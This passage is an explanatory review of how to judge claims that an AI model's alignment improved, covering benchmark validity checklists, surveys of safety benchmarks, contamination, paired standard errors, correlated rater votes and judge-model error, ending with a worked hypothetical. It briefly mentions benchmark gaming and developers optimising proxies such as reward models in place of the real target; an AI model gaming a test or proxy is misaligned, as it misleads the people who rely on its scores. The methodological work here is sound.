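1. Define the quality precisely, state what the definition leaves out, and measure its parts separately.
2. Measure only that quality, for example by checking whether a strict answer format lowers scores.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range, and check their quality.
4. Explain the limitations of any reused data.
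5. Prepare for contamination, which occurs when test items leak into training data, by testing for it and keeping some items private.
6. Report uncertainty, justify the number of items, and describe any human raters.
7. Analyse errors to see whether models fail for reasons unrelated to the quality.
8. Justify the claim that the test measures the quality, including how it relates to real uses and to similar tests.

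Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, the set of maths word problems that Li used to compare training methods. They consider it generally valid as a test of school maths, but models do significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because of contamination. GSM8K's designers also described it as useful for probing reasoning, and Bean and colleagues would want more support for that wider interpretation.

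### Safety benchmarks

Bean and colleagues discuss safety only briefly. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 81% tested only for risks their designers had specified in advance, and 68% used single exchanges, which would miss harms that build up over a long conversation. Only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Nearly all (94%) acknowledged uncertainty, but usually in a disclaimer.

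In 79% of the benchmarks, the main result was a pass or fail rate. Such a rate doesn't show how often users would encounter a failure. Yu and colleagues suggest a rough correction:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries that are of this kind

Their example is Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, which refused 97.8% of a benchmark's self-harm requests and 84.8% of its requests for sexual content. Their figures for how common such requests are in real conversations imply that the model would answer a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and a request for sexual content about once in 110. The exposure they print for sexual content is lower and doesn't match their own inputs. The exposures differ by a factor of about 800, even though the refusal rates look fairly similar. The estimate assumes that real requests resemble the test prompts, and it leaves out how serious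 each failure would be.

Safety benchmarks may also give conflicting results about which models are safe. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites a study by Gringras in which results on one safety benchmark hardly generalised to others.

### Two broader reviews

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviews about 100 papers from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. It groups the criticisms into nine problems, from poor documentation to gaming. One of the papers analysed four bias benchmarks and found severe weaknesses in how each defined what it measured. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT for bias with two of the four, CrowS-Pairs and Winogender.

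The review mainly adds an explanation of why weak practices persist. Companies use high scores in marketing, and researchers can publish more easily if they beat a record, so neither has much reason to look for faults in a popular test. Regulators have different needs, and the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are not ready to be the main source of safety assurance, though this is not the Commission's official position.

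In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies and connected faults in benchmarks with faults in alignment training, which researchers usually treat separately. In both cases, developers improve a proxy, such as a test score or a predicted preference, in the hope of improving a target they can't observe directly. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore want a check on the target that doesn't reuse the proxy's items, judge or reward model.

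They also recommend reporting a model's capability, its behaviour and its developer's openness separately. They illustrate this with a table of ten models whose capability scores range only from 0.86 to 0.92, while their scores for resisting 100 jailbreak attempts range from 0.15 to 0.52. They mark eight of the ten resistance scores as estimates in the accompanying list of sources, so the table is useful only as an illustration, as they present it, and not as evidence that equally capable models differ greatly in safety.

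### Limits of counting papers

A count of papers gives every benchmark the same weight, however widely it is used. Bean and colleagues' collection leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. It also provides evidence mostly about fixed tasks, since 81.3% of the benchmarks scored at least some answers by exact matching, while 17.1% used a judge model and 13.0% used human ratings. The 16% figure for statistics describes papers that introduce benchmarks, and the share may differ among developers' claims of better alignment.

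Eriksson and colleagues set out to collect criticism, so their review shows what can go wrong but not how often it does. The reviews also overlap. Ulurmak and Kurban took the 16% figure from Bean and colleagues, so their review does not independently confirm it.

### A two-point gain on 500 items

Readers can often estimate a missing error bar themselves. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores on the same items is about the same as that of one score alone. That standard error is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the proportion of correct answers and n is the number of items.

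Suppose a model solves 400 of 500 items before alignment training and 410 afterwards, a gain from 80% to 82%. The rule gives a standard error of about 1.8 points, nearly as large as the gain. Anyone who has both versions' answers can calculate it directly, because only the items on which the versions differ affect the gain. If the new version solves *b* items that the old one failed, and fails *c* items that the old one solved, then

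gain = (b − c) ÷ n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

If *b* is 40 and *c* is 30, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from −1.3 to +5.3 points. Treating the two scores as coming from different items would give a wider interval, from −2.9 to +6.9. Both intervals include zero, so the gain could be noise. By the paired formula, a gain of ten items would be significant only if the two versions differed on 26 items or fewer.

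The developer could have found this out before running the test. If the versions differ on 14% of items, as they do here, a benchmark needs about 2,700 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point gain. Miller gives a similar example in which detecting a three-point gain takes about 1,000 items.

Part of the noise comes from the model, which may solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Testers can reduce this noise by collecting several answers to each item and averaging the scores. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, using the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In a paired comparison, the difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. It rose to 3.5 standard errors after Wang averaged results over five successive stages of training. Averaging does not remove the uncertainty that comes from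 having only 500 tasks.

### Votes that are not independent

These formulas assume that each item or vote provides separate information. Questions about the same passage don't, and votes from the same rater may not either. If each rater casts *m* votes, and any two votes from one rater have a correlation of ρ, then

effective number of votes = total votes ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose 40 raters cast 50 votes each and prefer the new version 53% of the time. If all 2,000 votes were independent, the 95% interval would run from 50.8% to 55.2%, a small but significant lead. If votes by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, the 2,000 votes are worth about 580 independent ones, and the interval runs from 48.9% to 57.1%, which includes an even split. Different raters' votes may be correlated too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that raters often work for the same company,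 in the same region and under similar conditions, but how much this affects their preferences is an open question.

When models are used as judges, a single model often makes every judgement. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines how much results depend on the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. In tests of safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for these choices. Adding more items does not reduce the error that these choices introduce. Some of it cancels out when one judge compares two versions, because a strict judge is strict with both. A developer would still need to try other judges, because a judge's preference for one version's style does not cancel out.

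### Reading a claim of "improved alignment"

A hypothetical developer announces a new version of its assistant with "improved alignment" and reports the figures from the two examples above. Raters preferred the new version in 53% of 2,000 comparisons, and its average on five 100-item benchmarks rose from 80% to 82%.

| Benchmark | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6 |
| Programming | +5 |
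| General knowledge | +1 |
| Truthfulness | −1 |
| Refusing harmful requests | −1 |

The developer would have to start by defining alignment. If it means being helpful, honest and harmless, scores fell on the two benchmarks closest to honesty and harmlessness, and the average rose only because of gains in mathematics, programming and knowledge. The developer would also need to explain why an equal-weight average of these five tests suitably measures alignment. Each fall amounts to a single item, so the falls don't show that the model became worse. But 100 items are also too few for an equivalence test to rule out a loss of five points. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual standard-error formulas are unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

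The win rate should be reported with a description of the raters, their instructions and the prompts. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), crowdworkers and screened experts often disagreed about individual comparisons but ranked the same six models in the same order. The choice of raters may therefore matter little when models differ clearly, but it could matter more here, because a 53% win rate implies that the two versions are very similar. The developer would also have to show that the new version still leads when the answers are equally long, and that it does not give up correct answers when a user objects.

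Other explanations concern how the developer made and chose the new version. If the new version started from a stronger pretrained model, the gains in mathematics and programming may have nothing to do with alignment training. The developer would also have to check for leaked test items and read a sample of the failures to see what caused them. If the developer picked this version from a dozen candidates using the same tests, it would need to correct for multiple comparisons or, better, test the chosen version again on new prompts and items. The developer should keep at least one test of honesty and one of harmlessness out of both training and selection.

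If the developer could do all this and the gains held up, it could claim better alignment in the sense it had defined, for the kinds of use it had tested. Without evidence on honesty and harmlessness, it could claim only greater helpfulness on prompts like these. If longer or more flattering answers could explain the votes, it could say only that raters preferred the new version. Even that is uncertain given the intervals calculated above, so the developer could report only that these raters chose the new version's answers in 53% of comparisons, that the new version solved ten more of 500 test items, and that both differences may be due to chance.
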